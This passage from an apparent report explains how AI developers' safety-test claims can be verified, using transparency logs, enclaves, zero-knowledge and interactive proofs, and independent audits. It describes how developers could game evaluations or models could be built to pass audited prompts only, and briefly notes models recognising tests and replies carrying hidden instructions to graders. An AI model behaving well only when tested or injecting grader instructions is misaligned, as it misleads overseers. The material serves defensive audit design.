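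Most logs use a Merkle tree, a structure that makes such proofs short. Suppose a log has eight entries. The operator hashes each entry to get h1 to h8, then hashes neighbouring results together until only one hash, the root, is left:

```
                     root
              /                \
         h1234                  h5678
        /     \                /     \
     h12       h34          h56       h78
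    /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
   h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The operator signs the root. If Model M's attestation is entry 6, the hospital computes h6 from its own copy and receives three hashes from the operator: h5, h78 and h1234. It hashes h5 with h6 to get h56, h56 with h78 to get h5678, and h1234 with h5678 to get the root. If the result equals the signed root, entry 6 is in the log. The hospital doesn't need to see the other seven entries.

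Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries therefore needs a proof of 20 hashes. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte hashes, so that proof is 640 bytes long.

The tree can also show that the operator has only added entries. If the log grows from eight entries to 16, the new root is the hash of the old root and the root of the eight new entries. Anyone who kept the old root can repeat this calculation, and the result won't match the new root if the operator changed or removed any of the first eight entries. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines standard encodings for both kinds of proof. Birkholz and colleagues require receipts to support proofs of inclusion but leave proofs of consistent growth optional, so a relying party should check whether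 a log offers them.

### Independent monitoring

A dishonest operator could keep two trees and show the hospital one in which entry 6 reports 60 successful attacks and a regulator one in which it reports 20. Each would receive a valid proof for the root it was given. Birkholz and colleagues call this equivocation. The hospital and the regulator can discover it only if they compare roots, or if independent auditors collect signed roots from different places and check that each one extends the last. Two conflicting roots with the operator's signature would prove that the operator cheated.

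Somebody also has to check the log's entries. If a rogue employee signs a false report in the developer's name, the log records it without alerting anyone. Sigstore advises signers to monitor its log for their own identity, and was developing software for this in October 2025. Customers and researchers should monitor the log too, because a developer has little reason to draw attention to its own bad results.

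### Publishing the bundle

Finally, the developer publishes a bundle, a single file containing the envelope and the material needed to check it, such as the certificate, the timestamp and the proof from the log. The hospital can then check the signature years later without the developer's help.

Under SLSA's procedure for checking a verification summary, adapted to Model M, the hospital would check the signature against an identity it already trusts, compare the subject with the hash of its copy of the manifest, and confirm that the predicate type is the one it expected. It should also check the timestamp and the log proof. The hospital should keep its own copy of the bundle and the report, because Birkholz and colleagues leave the storage of statements out of scope, and a log that holds only hashes can show that a report existed but can't replace a lost one.

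### Standards and current use

Birkholz and colleagues' architecture is the main result so far of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF)'s work on Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). The IETF published it as a Proposed Standard in June 2026, together with the standard for receipts. A third document, edited by Birkholz, specifies how software communicates with a log. In late August, it was waiting for final editing before publication. The architecture's examples all concern software, but its rules apply to any signed statement, so they would allow a signed safety report.

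SCITT uses a binary signature format called COSE instead of DSSE, so a developer who signs with Sigstore's tools can't submit the same envelope directly to a SCITT log. The developer could put the in-toto statement inside a COSE envelope and sign again, but would then have to maintain two signatures. The Coalition for Secure AI prefers DSSE for signing models because it is simpler, but recommends considering COSE for complex workflows.

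NVIDIA and IBM already use OpenSSF Model Signing to sign model files, but not safety results. The format combines an in-toto statement, a DSSE envelope and a Sigstore bundle, and it accepts both short-lived certificates and traditional keys. When Maruseac and colleagues introduced it in June 2025, they reserved an optional section for custom information but said that support for it would come later. The October 2025 software release was still labelled "alpha" and listed signed model cards as a future plan. Until that support arrives, Model M's developer can sign its model files in this format but needs a separate in-toto statement for its test results.

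Sharif's document is at a much earlier stage. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit, and the IETF has not endorsed it. The "Standards Track" label at the top is the status its author hopes for. Under the draft's own terms, it should be cited only as work in progress, and it was due to expire on 2 October 2026 unless renewed. A vendor that relies on this draft to claim it follows "the IETF standard for model attestation" is therefore wrong. The draft would also be of limited use for safety reports, because its chain of signed records has no stage for testing.

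### Selective reporting

A developer can run a test five times, then sign, timestamp and log only the best result. Suppose the hospital's rule leaves a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model at the limit. If the five runs are independent, reporting only the best raises that chance to 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With 20 runs, it is 64%.

Medical researchers can also be tempted to change their plans after seeing results, and many journals require them to register a trial publicly before they enrol patients. Model M's developer could register its tests in a similar way. It states that it fixed its plan, goals and prompts on 14 September, but readers cannot verify this. If it had hashed them that day together with a secret random number, as in the commitment to secret weights, it could have logged the hash without revealing any prompts. An auditor who later received the number and the files could check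 that the developer had not dropped difficult goals or changed the grader after seeing the results.

The developer could also hash each prompt separately, adding a different random number to each so that nobody could guess the prompt from its hash, and log the root of a Merkle tree. The developer could then reveal one prompt and prove that it was in the original set. For Model M's 900 goals and prompts, the proof would contain at most ten hashes. Sharif proposes the same kind of proof for documents in training data.

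A commitment to a plan doesn't reveal how many times the developer carried it out. The developer should therefore number every run and log its start before sending the first prompt, then log the outcome even if the run failed. For Model M, the entries would have been:

| Date in 2026 | Log entry |
|---|---|
| 31 August | Hash of the first plan and its prompts |
| 1 September | Run 1 starts |
| 12 September | Run 1 ends: 12 successes on 200 goals, 45 of 500 acceptable prompts refused |
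| 14 September | Hash of the second plan and its prompts |
| 15 September | Run 2 starts |
| 15 September | Run 2 stops after 50 goals, with 11 successes, because the input filter was off |
| 16 September | Run 3 starts |
| 26 September | Run 3 ends: 60 successes on 400 goals, 35 of 500 acceptable prompts refused |

If the developer had left run 2 out of its report, the hospital would have seen that the run had started but had no reported result, and asked what had happened. The developer and the hospital could also agree that a run with no outcome within 30 days counts as a failure. A developer that doesn't want to publish figures immediately can log the hash of the results and reveal the results later.

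For this to work, the hospital must be able to find all the entries. SCITT lets signers group statements under a shared subject identifier, but the signer chooses the identifier. Model M's developer could log good runs as "Model M" and bad ones under a code name, or sign the bad ones with another account. It could also commit to ten plans and later reveal only the one that gave the best result. The first entry should therefore name the identifier and account the developer will use for every test of the model, and the developer should have to explain every plan it commits to but never reveals. A run signed with an undisclosed account would still go undetected.

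Private rehearsals are harder to prevent. The timestamp of 14 September shows that the plan existed by then, but the developer could already have tried it. Suppose the developer had secretly run the 400 goals in August, found the 60 that succeeded and adjusted the input filter to block 30 of them. The official test would then have given about 30 successes (7.5%), with a correct manifest, a plan logged in advance and no gap in the run numbers. Against new goals, the model might be as weak as before. Developers should test their models privately and fix what they find, but use different goals for the official test.

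One partial remedy is to commit to a pool of 4,000 goals and then choose 400 of them with a random number nobody could have predicted, such as the result of a later public lottery. The developer could still rehearse, but would have to fix weaknesses across the whole pool to be sure of a better score, and such fixes are more likely to work on new goals too. A stronger remedy is to let an outside party write the goals and keep them secret until the test. Neither remedy shows that the test took place, since the developer could log a plan, wait ten days and invent the 60 successes.

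## Showing that the test was run as stated

To rule out an invented result, the hospital needs evidence that a known test program ran on Model M and produced the 60 successes on 400 goals. A processor can provide this evidence by signing a record of the software it runs. The developer can also prove the computation mathematically, or let an auditor recheck a random part of it.

### How a processor reports what it is running

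A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is an isolated part of a processor that can issue a signed report of the software it is running. Checking this report is called remote attestation. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the hardware features that make this possible. The processor encrypts whatever the enclave writes to memory and keeps the key in registers that no software can read. The machine's owner can see when and where the enclave uses memory, but not the data.

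As the enclave starts, the processor hashes each piece of software and adds the hash to a special register:

new value = Hash(old value, hash of the next piece)

The final value, called the measurement, depends on every piece and on their order. Software can extend the register but not overwrite it. If the developer changed one line of the test program, the measurement would be different.

The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each chip. The chip uses this key to certify a second key, which signs the report, and the manufacturer's certificates show that both keys belong to a genuine chip. Besides the measurement, the report can contain a little data from the enclave's software, such as the hash of a model or a test result.

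*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for a relying party. The signature must lead back to the manufacturer, the measurement must match one that the relying party already trusts, and the report must contain a random number that the relying party has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report. The hospital can't send a random number to a test that ended last month, so either an auditor would have to send one when the test starts, or the hospital would have to rely on the date of the log entry.

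The second check requires the hospital to know which software a measurement stands for. If the auditor publishes the source code and build instructions, anyone can build the program and compare measurements. Somebody still has to read the code, because a test program that counts every reply as harmless also has a valid measurement. Bicakci writes that attestation certifies only that the right model and software processed the right input, not that the model made a good decision.

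### Running the audit inside an enclave

*Attestable Audits* (June 2025) applies this hardware to AI benchmarks in three steps.

| Step | What enters the enclave | What the signed report ties together |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The full model | The hashes of the full model and of a quantised copy |
| Audit | The quantised copy, the test program and the prompts | The hash of the copy, the hash of the program and prompts, and the result |
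| Serve | The audited model and a user's prompt | The hash of the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result |

At the start of each step, the enclave creates a new pair of keys and issues a report that contains the public key. The developer checks the report, then encrypts the model so that only this enclave can read it. In the audit step, the auditor does the same with the test program and prompts. The auditor therefore never sees the weights, and the prompts stay hidden from the developer during the test, even if the enclave is in the developer's own building.

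Enclaves have little memory, so in the preparation step the enclave quantises the model, encrypts the smaller copy and returns it to the developer. In the audit step, the enclave runs the test program in a sandbox, so that malicious code in the program or the model can't interfere with the measurements. It then publishes the result and the report in a transparency log. In the last step, the enclave downloads the earlier reports from the log and shuts down if the developer loads a model with a different hash. Users can then get a signed report with each reply.

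The protocol leaves some gaps that an implementer would have to close. According to the paper's text, the audit report includes the result, but in the pseudocode, the command that creates the report includes only the hashes of the model and the audit. If a programmer followed the pseudocode literally, whoever controls the machine could publish a false result beside a genuine report.

The machine's owner also controls the enclave's connection to the outside world, and the paper's security analysis excludes attacks that block communication. An owner who dislikes a result could therefore stop it from reaching the log and run the test again. The developer would still need to log the start of every numbered run.

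The preparation report shows that the quantised model came from the full one, but not that they behave alike. *Attestable Audits* suggests that a provider could serve the full model and present the audit of the quantised copy as a valid approximation. This is too generous for a safety attestation, because a test of one model is weak evidence about the other until someone compares them on the same goals.

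For Model M's attack test, the enclave would also have to hold the two filters, the system prompt, and the language models that reword failed requests and grade the replies. If the grader ran outside the enclave, the developer could send back false verdicts.

Bicakci's design uses a language model in an enclave to score grant applications, and ties each score to the hashes of the application, the model and the scoring rules. The grader could also run in an enclave, which would tie each verdict on Model M to the reply and the grading criteria in the same way. Bicakci also warns that applicants may hide instructions to the scoring model in their documents. A tested model's reply could contain such instructions too, so the test program should treat replies as untrusted text.

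### What the prototype cost

The researchers tested their protocol on Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the size of Model M, with its weights cut to four bits each. They ran it in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summaries and toxic replies. For comparison, they also ran the model on ordinary processors without an enclave, and a 16-bit version on a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs language models.

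| Setup | Price per hour | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $0.38 | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $0.19 | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $0.38 | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| GPU, no enclave | $0.89 | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives this ratio as 21.7, but that figure matches the price on four cores without an enclave ($2.61) divided by the GPU price. The enclave roughly doubled the cost, mainly because it needed a machine twice as large. Most of the remaining difference comes from running the model without a GPU.

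A test like Model M's would be affordable in the enclave, even at 48 times the GPU cost. The attack test produced 3,660 replies and the over-refusal test 500. At 300 tokens each, that is about 1.25 million tokens, which would cost $72 in the enclave and $1.50 on the GPU. Time is the bigger problem, because the test would take nearly eight days in the enclave instead of under two hours on the GPU. The attacker and grader models would add to both the cost and the time.

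Quantisation may have lowered quality. The model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly in the enclave and 58.9% on the GPU, though the two setups also allowed different lengths of text. It gave toxic replies to 12 of 500 prompts (2.4%) in the enclave and 13 of 500 (2.6%) on the GPU. These counts are too small to show that quantisation leaves safety unchanged, since 12 out of 500 is compatible with a true rate from 1.4% to 4.1%. The prototype shows that a safety benchmark can run in an enclave, but it provides little evidence about adversarial tests because only 1.78% of the prompts in the toxicity benchmark are jailbreak attempts.

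### GPU enclaves, Cove and hardware flaws

Newer hardware should make the test much cheaper and faster. NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a confidential mode with its own signed report. According to Gloria Z, the GPU can set up an encrypted link with an enclave on the main processor, and the enclave can add the GPU's report to its own. *Attestable Audits* estimates that such a setup could cost as little as five times as much as ordinary inference. The paper doesn't measure this, but if the estimate is right, Model M's test would cost about $7.50 and take less than nine hours.

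Model M would fit on a single GPU, but the largest commercial models need many. In 2025, the prototype's designers wrote that confidential GPUs could not yet work together on one model, and in June 2026 Gloria Z still listed the size of frontier models as a challenge. She expects commercial demand to help, because Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use enclaves to keep users' messages to AI models private, and verifying an audit requires much the same technology.

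*Cove*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, provides reusable software steps, each with its own signed report, that auditors can join together. Earlier projects built a separate protocol for each kind of audit and had to establish a new chain of trust every time the parties changed. *Cove* would suit an audit of Model M in which the developer supplies the weights, a testing company supplies the goals and another company supplies the grader, and none of them wants to show its files to the others. The open-source version runs on Intel's TDX enclaves, and its developers used it to run a confidential benchmark from start to finish.

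All these designs depend on the chip's security. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to learn secrets from enclaves by watching their side effects, to disrupt them with malicious interrupts, and to make the processor use the wrong memory. The signed report identifies the chip's firmware, so a relying party can reject versions with known flaws. But if someone discovers a flaw next year, the hospital will have to ask whether the developer could have used it to forge this year's report.

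The parties could repeat the audit on chips from several manufacturers and let the hospital choose which report to trust. This reduces the risk of forgery but increases the risk of theft, since a single compromised chip would expose the weights and the prompts. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem. A relying party can read published source code, but it can't easily inspect a chip to confirm that it works as the manufacturer describes.

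### Zero-knowledge proofs of a test result

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. It proves that somebody carried out a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about the secret inputs. Model M's developer would first publish a commitment to the weights. The public claim would be "The committed model gives harmful replies to 12 of these 400 prompts", and the secret inputs would be the weights and the random number behind the commitment. Software translates the computation into equations, and the developer proves that it knows secret values satisfying all of them. The auditor can check the proof without running the model.

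South and colleagues applied this idea to model evaluation in 2024, in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zk-SNARKs*. The main obstacle was and still is speed. *Attestable Audits* describes their method as orders of magnitude slower than its own. In April 2026, Bicakci called proofs for language models with tens of billions of parameters "computationally prohibitive". Gloria Z writes that such proofs slow inference by several orders of magnitude. If a proof took 1,000 times as long as ordinary inference, Model M's test would take more than two months instead of under two hours, and at 10,000 times it would take nearly two years.

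Randomness is also a difficulty, because at a temperature of 0.7 the server uses random numbers to pick each token. If the developer chose those numbers, it could try many sets and prove only the run with the safest replies. The parties would have to derive the numbers from a public value that nobody knew when the developer committed to the model. The proof would also have to cover the grader, which adds another language model to the computation. If a person grades the replies, the proof can't cover that person's judgement.

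### Letting the developer do most of the work

An auditor who can send prompts to Model M can check the reported results by repeating a random sample of goals, without a proof of every calculation. Suppose the developer reports 40 successes on 400 goals when the true number is 60. At least 20 of the reported results, or 5%, must be false. If the auditor asks for the result of every goal and then repeats 59 at random, the chance of missing every false result is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%.

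In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, a theoretical paper from September 2026, Couteau, Melissaris and Paris work out how far this division of labour can go. They set two error thresholds, separated by a gap *g*. A claim within the smaller error of the truth should pass, and a claim off by more than the larger error should fail. The developer has to evaluate a number of prompts proportional to 1/*g*², but the auditor only a number proportional to 1/*g*. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of prompts for the developer and only doubles it for the auditor. The researchers also prove that, apart from constant factors, no protocol of this kind can do better.

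One of their methods avoids sending all the individual results. The developer first reports only the total, say 40, then separate totals for the first and second half of the goals, which must add up to 40. The auditor picks one half at random, and they keep splitting it the same way until a single goal is left, which the auditor evaluates. If the original total is false, at least one of the halves must have a false total too, and so on down to a single goal. Each run of this procedure has a chance of catching the developer that is at least the difference between the claimed and true rates, which is 5% here. The auditor repeats it until the chance of missing the lie is small enough.

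How much less work the auditor has to do depends on where the prompts come from. If they have to be real messages from users, the auditor must still collect about 1/*g*² of them, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no amount of interaction can generally reduce this number. If a public program generates the prompts, the parties can use a later lottery result to choose which ones it produces. The developer then evaluates Model M on them once, and any number of auditors can check its claims with little work.

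Generating the prompts with a program weakens the guarantee, because it then covers only prompts from that program. Let τ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the program and real users assign to any set of prompts. An overall rate could be wrong by a further τ. For a category that makes up a share β of the generated prompts, the error can be as large as 2τ/(β − τ). If τ is 5% and malware makes up a quarter of the generated prompts, the success rate for real malware requests could differ from the rate for generated ones by up to 50 percentage points, which would make the guarantee for that category nearly useless.

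The developer and auditor may also disagree about whether a reply is harmful. If they disagree on a share κ of the prompts, the usable gap shrinks from *g* to *g* − 2κ. The table applies the paper's formulas to a gap of 10 percentage points, with at most a 5% chance of each kind of wrong decision.

| Disagreement between graders | Prompts the developer evaluates | Prompts the auditor evaluates |
|---|---|---|
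| None | About 17,500 | About 1,300 |
| 2% | About 48,700 | About 3,650 |
| 5% or more | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Even the first row requires far more prompts than Model M's whole test. The formulas come from conservative bounds, so a practical audit could probably use fewer prompts. Still, the method seems better suited to large automated tests than to 400 handwritten goals.

The protocol also assumes, but doesn't prove, that the developer fixed the model beforehand and that the auditor's prompts reach that same model. Because Model M's replies vary, an auditor who repeats a goal may get a different result even if the developer is honest. To prevent this, the parties would have to fix the random numbers, as they would for a zero-knowledge proof.

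### How a bad model can pass with valid proofs

Even if the developer ran the test on the right model and has a flawless proof of it, the result may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in service, because the developer may have built the model to pass that particular test. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) shows how misleading such a result can be.

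Their example is an insurance company that uses a decision tree to approve or deny claims. A decision tree sorts cases by asking a series of questions, such as whether the claimant is over 50. An auditor requires high accuracy, but the company wants to deny as many claims as it can. If the company knows the audit data in advance, it can forge its training data as follows:

1. Include every case from the audit data with the correct answer.
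2. For each of these cases, add near-copies in which one feature is slightly higher or lower, and label them all "deny".
3. Train the tree in the standard way until it fits all the training data.

The finished tree gives the right answer on every audit case and denies almost everything else. The company can then validly prove that it trained the tree correctly, that the committed tree is the one in use, and that the tree is accurate on the audit data, because all three claims are true.

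Luck and colleagues tried a version of this attack on six public datasets, using 1,000 audit cases in most. In one attack, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data from the same source. The attack also worked when the company knew only part of the audit data. A similar method produced models that appeared to treat men and women equally during the audit but treated them very differently afterwards.

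Comparing the training data with the audit data may not expose the company, because it can add extra copies of the audit cases until the averages match. Two standard statistical tests failed to detect any of the forged datasets, and if anything the forged data looked more like the audit data than honest data did.

The researchers stress that the cryptography in earlier work is sound, but a proof about a fixed set of prompts doesn't cover other prompts. Of nine published certification schemes they examined, six were at least partly open to the attack, in several cases because their designers proposed using public datasets. Enclaves alone don't prevent the attack either. The *Attestable Audits* prototype ran public benchmarks, so a developer could have trained on them beforehand and still received a genuine report.

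### Fixing the model before drawing the test

The remedy is for the developer to commit to the model before the auditor draws the test data. The auditor draws the data independently of the model and its training data. The developer can then no longer fit the model to the test, because any change to the model would break the commitment.

Luck and colleagues prove what this achieves. Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is *t*, and the auditor accepts a model if its measured rate on *n* independent cases is at most *t* + δ. The chance of accepting a model whose true rate is above *t* + 2δ is then at most

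2*e*^(−2*n*δ²).

With 10,000 cases and δ = 2 percentage points, the chance is less than one in 1,000. With only 400 goals, keeping the chance below 5% requires a δ of 6.8 points. If the hospital's limit were 5%, the guarantee would allow a true rate of up to 18.6%. The formula gives a loose limit for rare events because it has to hold for any rate, and the Wilson interval gives a much tighter one for the same data. But both calculations assume that the auditor chose the goals after the developer fixed the model.

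The commitment for Model M has to cover the whole manifest, because a developer who knew the 400 goals could block them with the input filter without changing the hash of the weights.

In a zero-knowledge audit, the developer usually sees the test data when it computes the proof, so the auditor needs new data for every audit. Luck and colleagues suggest hiding the data with further cryptography, or testing continuously on users' data. An enclave can also hide the data. In the *Attestable Audits* protocol, the enclave receives the model before the test data and publishes only one overall result. An auditor could therefore reuse a private set of prompts, although a developer who submits many slightly different models could learn something from each score.

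### How far this applies to chat models

The argument about order applies to any model. The proof of the remedy doesn't depend on how the model works, and it still holds with "the reply is harmful" in place of "the prediction is wrong".

The percentages for decision trees don't carry over to other kinds of models. A decision tree can isolate each audit case in a tiny region and behave differently everywhere else, which is much harder for other kinds of models to do. When Luck and colleagues attacked a neural network on employment data, it scored 88.8% on the audit data and 69.8% on fresh data. That 19-point gap is serious but far smaller than the largest one for decision trees. Luck and colleagues didn't test a language model.

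A language model trained to refuse 400 known goals would probably also refuse many similar ones, so part of the improvement could be real. But a developer who wanted the model to behave well only on test prompts could try something like the trigger-word instruction that Su and colleagues added to a system prompt.

Motives also differ, since the insurer profits from every wrong denial, while a chat model's developer gains little from harmful replies. The developer does gain from skipping expensive safety work and from having a model that rarely annoys customers with refusals. The more likely problem is therefore that the developer patches the model against the known goals without fixing the underlying weakness.

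The remedy is also harder to apply to attacks, because nobody has a list of real attackers' goals. If an auditor writes 400 new goals after the developer commits to Model M, the developer can't train on them, but the auditor can't ensure that they are representative. The auditor should also use attack software that the developer hasn't been able to practise against. The remedy is easier to apply to over-refusal, because an auditor could draw acceptable requests from real messages whose senders have agreed to their use.

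Fresh prompts also don't help if the model recognises tests in general, for example by a style that auditors share.

The methods can be combined, and the last row of the table is an addition to any of the others.

| Method | What the relying party must trust | Cost | What stays unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed and logged report | The developer's word | Almost nothing beyond the test | That the test took place |
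| Enclave without a GPU | The chip's manufacturer and whoever reviewed the test program | About 48 times GPU inference in the 2025 prototype | That the prompts were new to the developer, the grader was right and nobody suppressed a worse run |
| Enclave with a GPU | The same, plus the GPU's manufacturer | Perhaps five times ordinary inference, by estimate | The same |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the software that turns the model into equations | Several orders of magnitude slower than inference | That the prompts were new to the developer, and any judgement made by people |
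| Interactive proof | That the auditor's prompts reach the claimed model | About 1/*g*² evaluations for the developer and 1/*g* for each auditor, times a constant | That the developer fixed the model first, and that generated prompts resemble real ones |
| Fixing the model before drawing the test | Whoever draws the prompts | New prompts for each audit, unless they stay secret | That the prompts resemble real attacks, and that the model behaves the same outside tests |

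## Who checks the claim and signs it

Most of these methods need an outsider to write new goals, review the test program or read the replies. The outsider's signature is useful to the hospital only if they could have found a problem and were free to report it. That depends on what they were allowed to see, who pays them, and who decides what to publish.

### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the developer tests its own model and signs the result, as Model M's developer has done so far. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, criticised this practice in a talk reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. She said companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

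In the second arrangement, the developer gives its 400 goals, attack software and grader to an outside evaluator, who runs them on the live service. If the evaluator got between 47 and 73 successes, the tolerance for a rerun, that would be good evidence that the developer hadn't invented its 60. But the rerun wouldn't correct for easy goals or a lenient grader.

In the third arrangement, the evaluator writes its own goals and uses its own attack. Suppose the attack succeeded on 92 of 400 new goals (23%). If the new goals were of the same kind as the developer's, chance would explain only 40 to 80 successes. The higher count may mean that the evaluator's goals were harder, that its attack was stronger, or that the developer tuned the filters to its own goals. The hospital would want to see the 23% whichever explanation is right, but the contract may let the developer decide whether to publish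 it. A developer who can withhold reports can also hire several evaluators and publish only the best result, which raises the chance of a wrong pass just as repeating its own test does.

In the fourth arrangement, a public body tests the model on data that no developer has seen. But a public body's involvement doesn't determine who may publish the results. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* describes an earlier agreement with the US AI Safety Institute that let developers have Scale AI test their models and then choose whether to share the results with the institute.

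| Arrangement | Access the tester needs | Who usually pays | Who decides on publication | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tests and signs | None beyond what it has | Developer | Developer | Anything, including an invented result |
| Evaluator runs the developer's test | The live service and the test files | Developer | Whoever the contract names | Easy goals, a lenient grader, or a model tuned to the test |
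| Evaluator designs and runs its own test | The live service, and preferably a version without filters | Developer or a charity | Whoever the contract names | A special version for the evaluator, a suppressed report, or an evaluator who wants the next contract |
| Public body tests on unseen data | The model, or an interface to it | Public body, at least for the infrastructure | Public body, if its rules require publication | A submitted version that differs from the one on sale, or tasks unlike the buyer's |

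An outside evaluator should sign its statement with its own key. If Model M's developer signed a report into which it had copied the evaluator's figures, the hospital would have only the developer's word that the evaluator had found them. The developer could sign the manifest, and the evaluator could sign a separate statement with the manifest's hash as its subject. The developer would then be responsible for the claim about which system it supplied, and the evaluator for the claim about how that system behaved. The evaluator should also log the start of its test under its own identity, so that the hospital can notice if a result is missing.

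### What evaluators may see and publish

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that developers usually grant access to private information under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Sometimes even the evaluator's name is undisclosed. The developer can strongly influence when the assessment takes place, what it covers and what becomes public.

This secrecy also makes independence hard to study. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examines twelve evaluation projects but relies on outward signs of access and independence because the contract terms were undisclosed.

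Some recent assessors had more access than an ordinary customer. In 2025, METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR considered Anthropic's methods, test results, deployment information and descriptions of safeguards. It also saw an unredacted version of a relevant safety document, so it could comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

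In its risk analysis of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also forecast later models, drawing on private statements from OpenAI about its plans. An evaluator with only API access could not have made that forecast, but METR had to rely on OpenAI's own account of those plans.

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that access also limits the choice of test. For example, an evaluator who can't switch off Model M's filters can't easily tell whether the model or a filter refused a request. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, describes outside assessment in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) as a way to confirm safety claims and add independence "where appropriate". That wording lets developers decide when they need outside assessment.

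The developer and the evaluator should agree on a contract before the test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that it cover access rights, the handling of sensitive information, independence and legal protection. Clear access rights make it harder for a developer to cut off an evaluator who has found something worrying. Evaluators can't foresee all the access they will need, so the contract should also include a way to request more. Replacing evaluators from time to time keeps them from growing too close to the company, though each new team has to learn the system from scratch.

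Both the developer and the evaluator have secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods protect the evaluator's secrets especially poorly. Under the EU code, developers promise not to store or analyse test prompts without permission. In addition to such a promise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators add canary data, distinctive text that can later reveal whether a model was trained on the test. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried secure hardware that hides each side's material from the other, but only on small systems that were not in public use.

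The first standard for these arrangements is AEF-1. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which eight organisations, including METR and RAND, founded in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 has the following requirements, among others:

- Payment must not depend on the result.
- Evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.
- Evaluators must be free to choose their methods and their criteria for success.

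The standard also covers disclosure of the evaluator's identity, the scope, and any limits on access and publication. The publication limits matter particularly to the hospital because they show whether the developer could have withheld a bad result.

Evaluators can disclose financial dependence more easily than they can avoid it. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees typically counts as a threat to independence. If an evaluator earns $4 million a year in fees, including $500,000 from Model M's developer, that developer's share is 12.5%, which exceeds the 10% limit but not the 15% limit. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI may need a higher limit because so few companies build leading models.

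### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They describe their cost estimates as loose and very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | Estimated cost | What auditors can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a system through an API, with filters on or off, and some internal information |
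| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, computing records, and staff from several departments |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | The internals of every model, the training data, and any process or decision |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, physical sites and samples of hardware |

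At AAL-1, the auditors run their own tests but accept most of the company's statements. They could attack Model M with private goals for three weeks and find weaknesses that ordinary methods expose. They would probably not discover that the developer had hidden run 2, in which attacks achieved 11 of 50 goals with the input filter off. Their conclusion should therefore state how long they had and what access they used.

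At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat some of the company's tests, read its records, and check that the audited model matches the one in service. They could find run 2 in the test logs if it was in their sample. They still assume that the rest of the records resemble the sample and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

AAL-3 auditors can follow major training runs and release decisions as they happen, so they would probably discover a second series of tests run under a code name. Several accredited auditors take part, somebody other than the audited company pays them, and an oversight body can inspect their work. A company could still deceive them by tampering with the monitoring equipment.

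AAL-4 is meant to work even if a rich and determined company tries to cheat. Separate teams make surprise inspections, whistleblowers can earn rewards, and engineers take chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues borrowed the idea from arms control, and think that an agreement between the United States and China might need it. In January 2026 they considered AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 very difficult at best. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year with heavy investment.

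Model M's attestation falls below AAL-1 because nobody outside the company has tested the model. Its detailed report, hashes and log entries make the developer's claims easier to check later, but they don't replace an outside test. Running the test in an enclave wouldn't raise the attestation to AAL-4, although hardware attestation is one of that level's methods. The enclave would support one claim about 400 goals and provide no information about the rest of the company.

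The levels cover whole companies because an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the others. Model M's developer might sell another customer a version with weaker filters, or leave the weights on a poorly protected server, where a thief could steal them and run the model without any filters. A regulator needs to know about both. The hospital mostly needs to know about the version it will use, so a company-wide audit may cost more than its purchase justifies.

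Such an audit could also omit refusal quality, which is half of what the hospital wants measured. The list of proposed audit topics includes deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction, but not over-refusal. The UK AI Security Institute likewise gives priority to misuse, effects on society and autonomous systems. The hospital would have to ask the auditor separately to measure refusals of acceptable requests.

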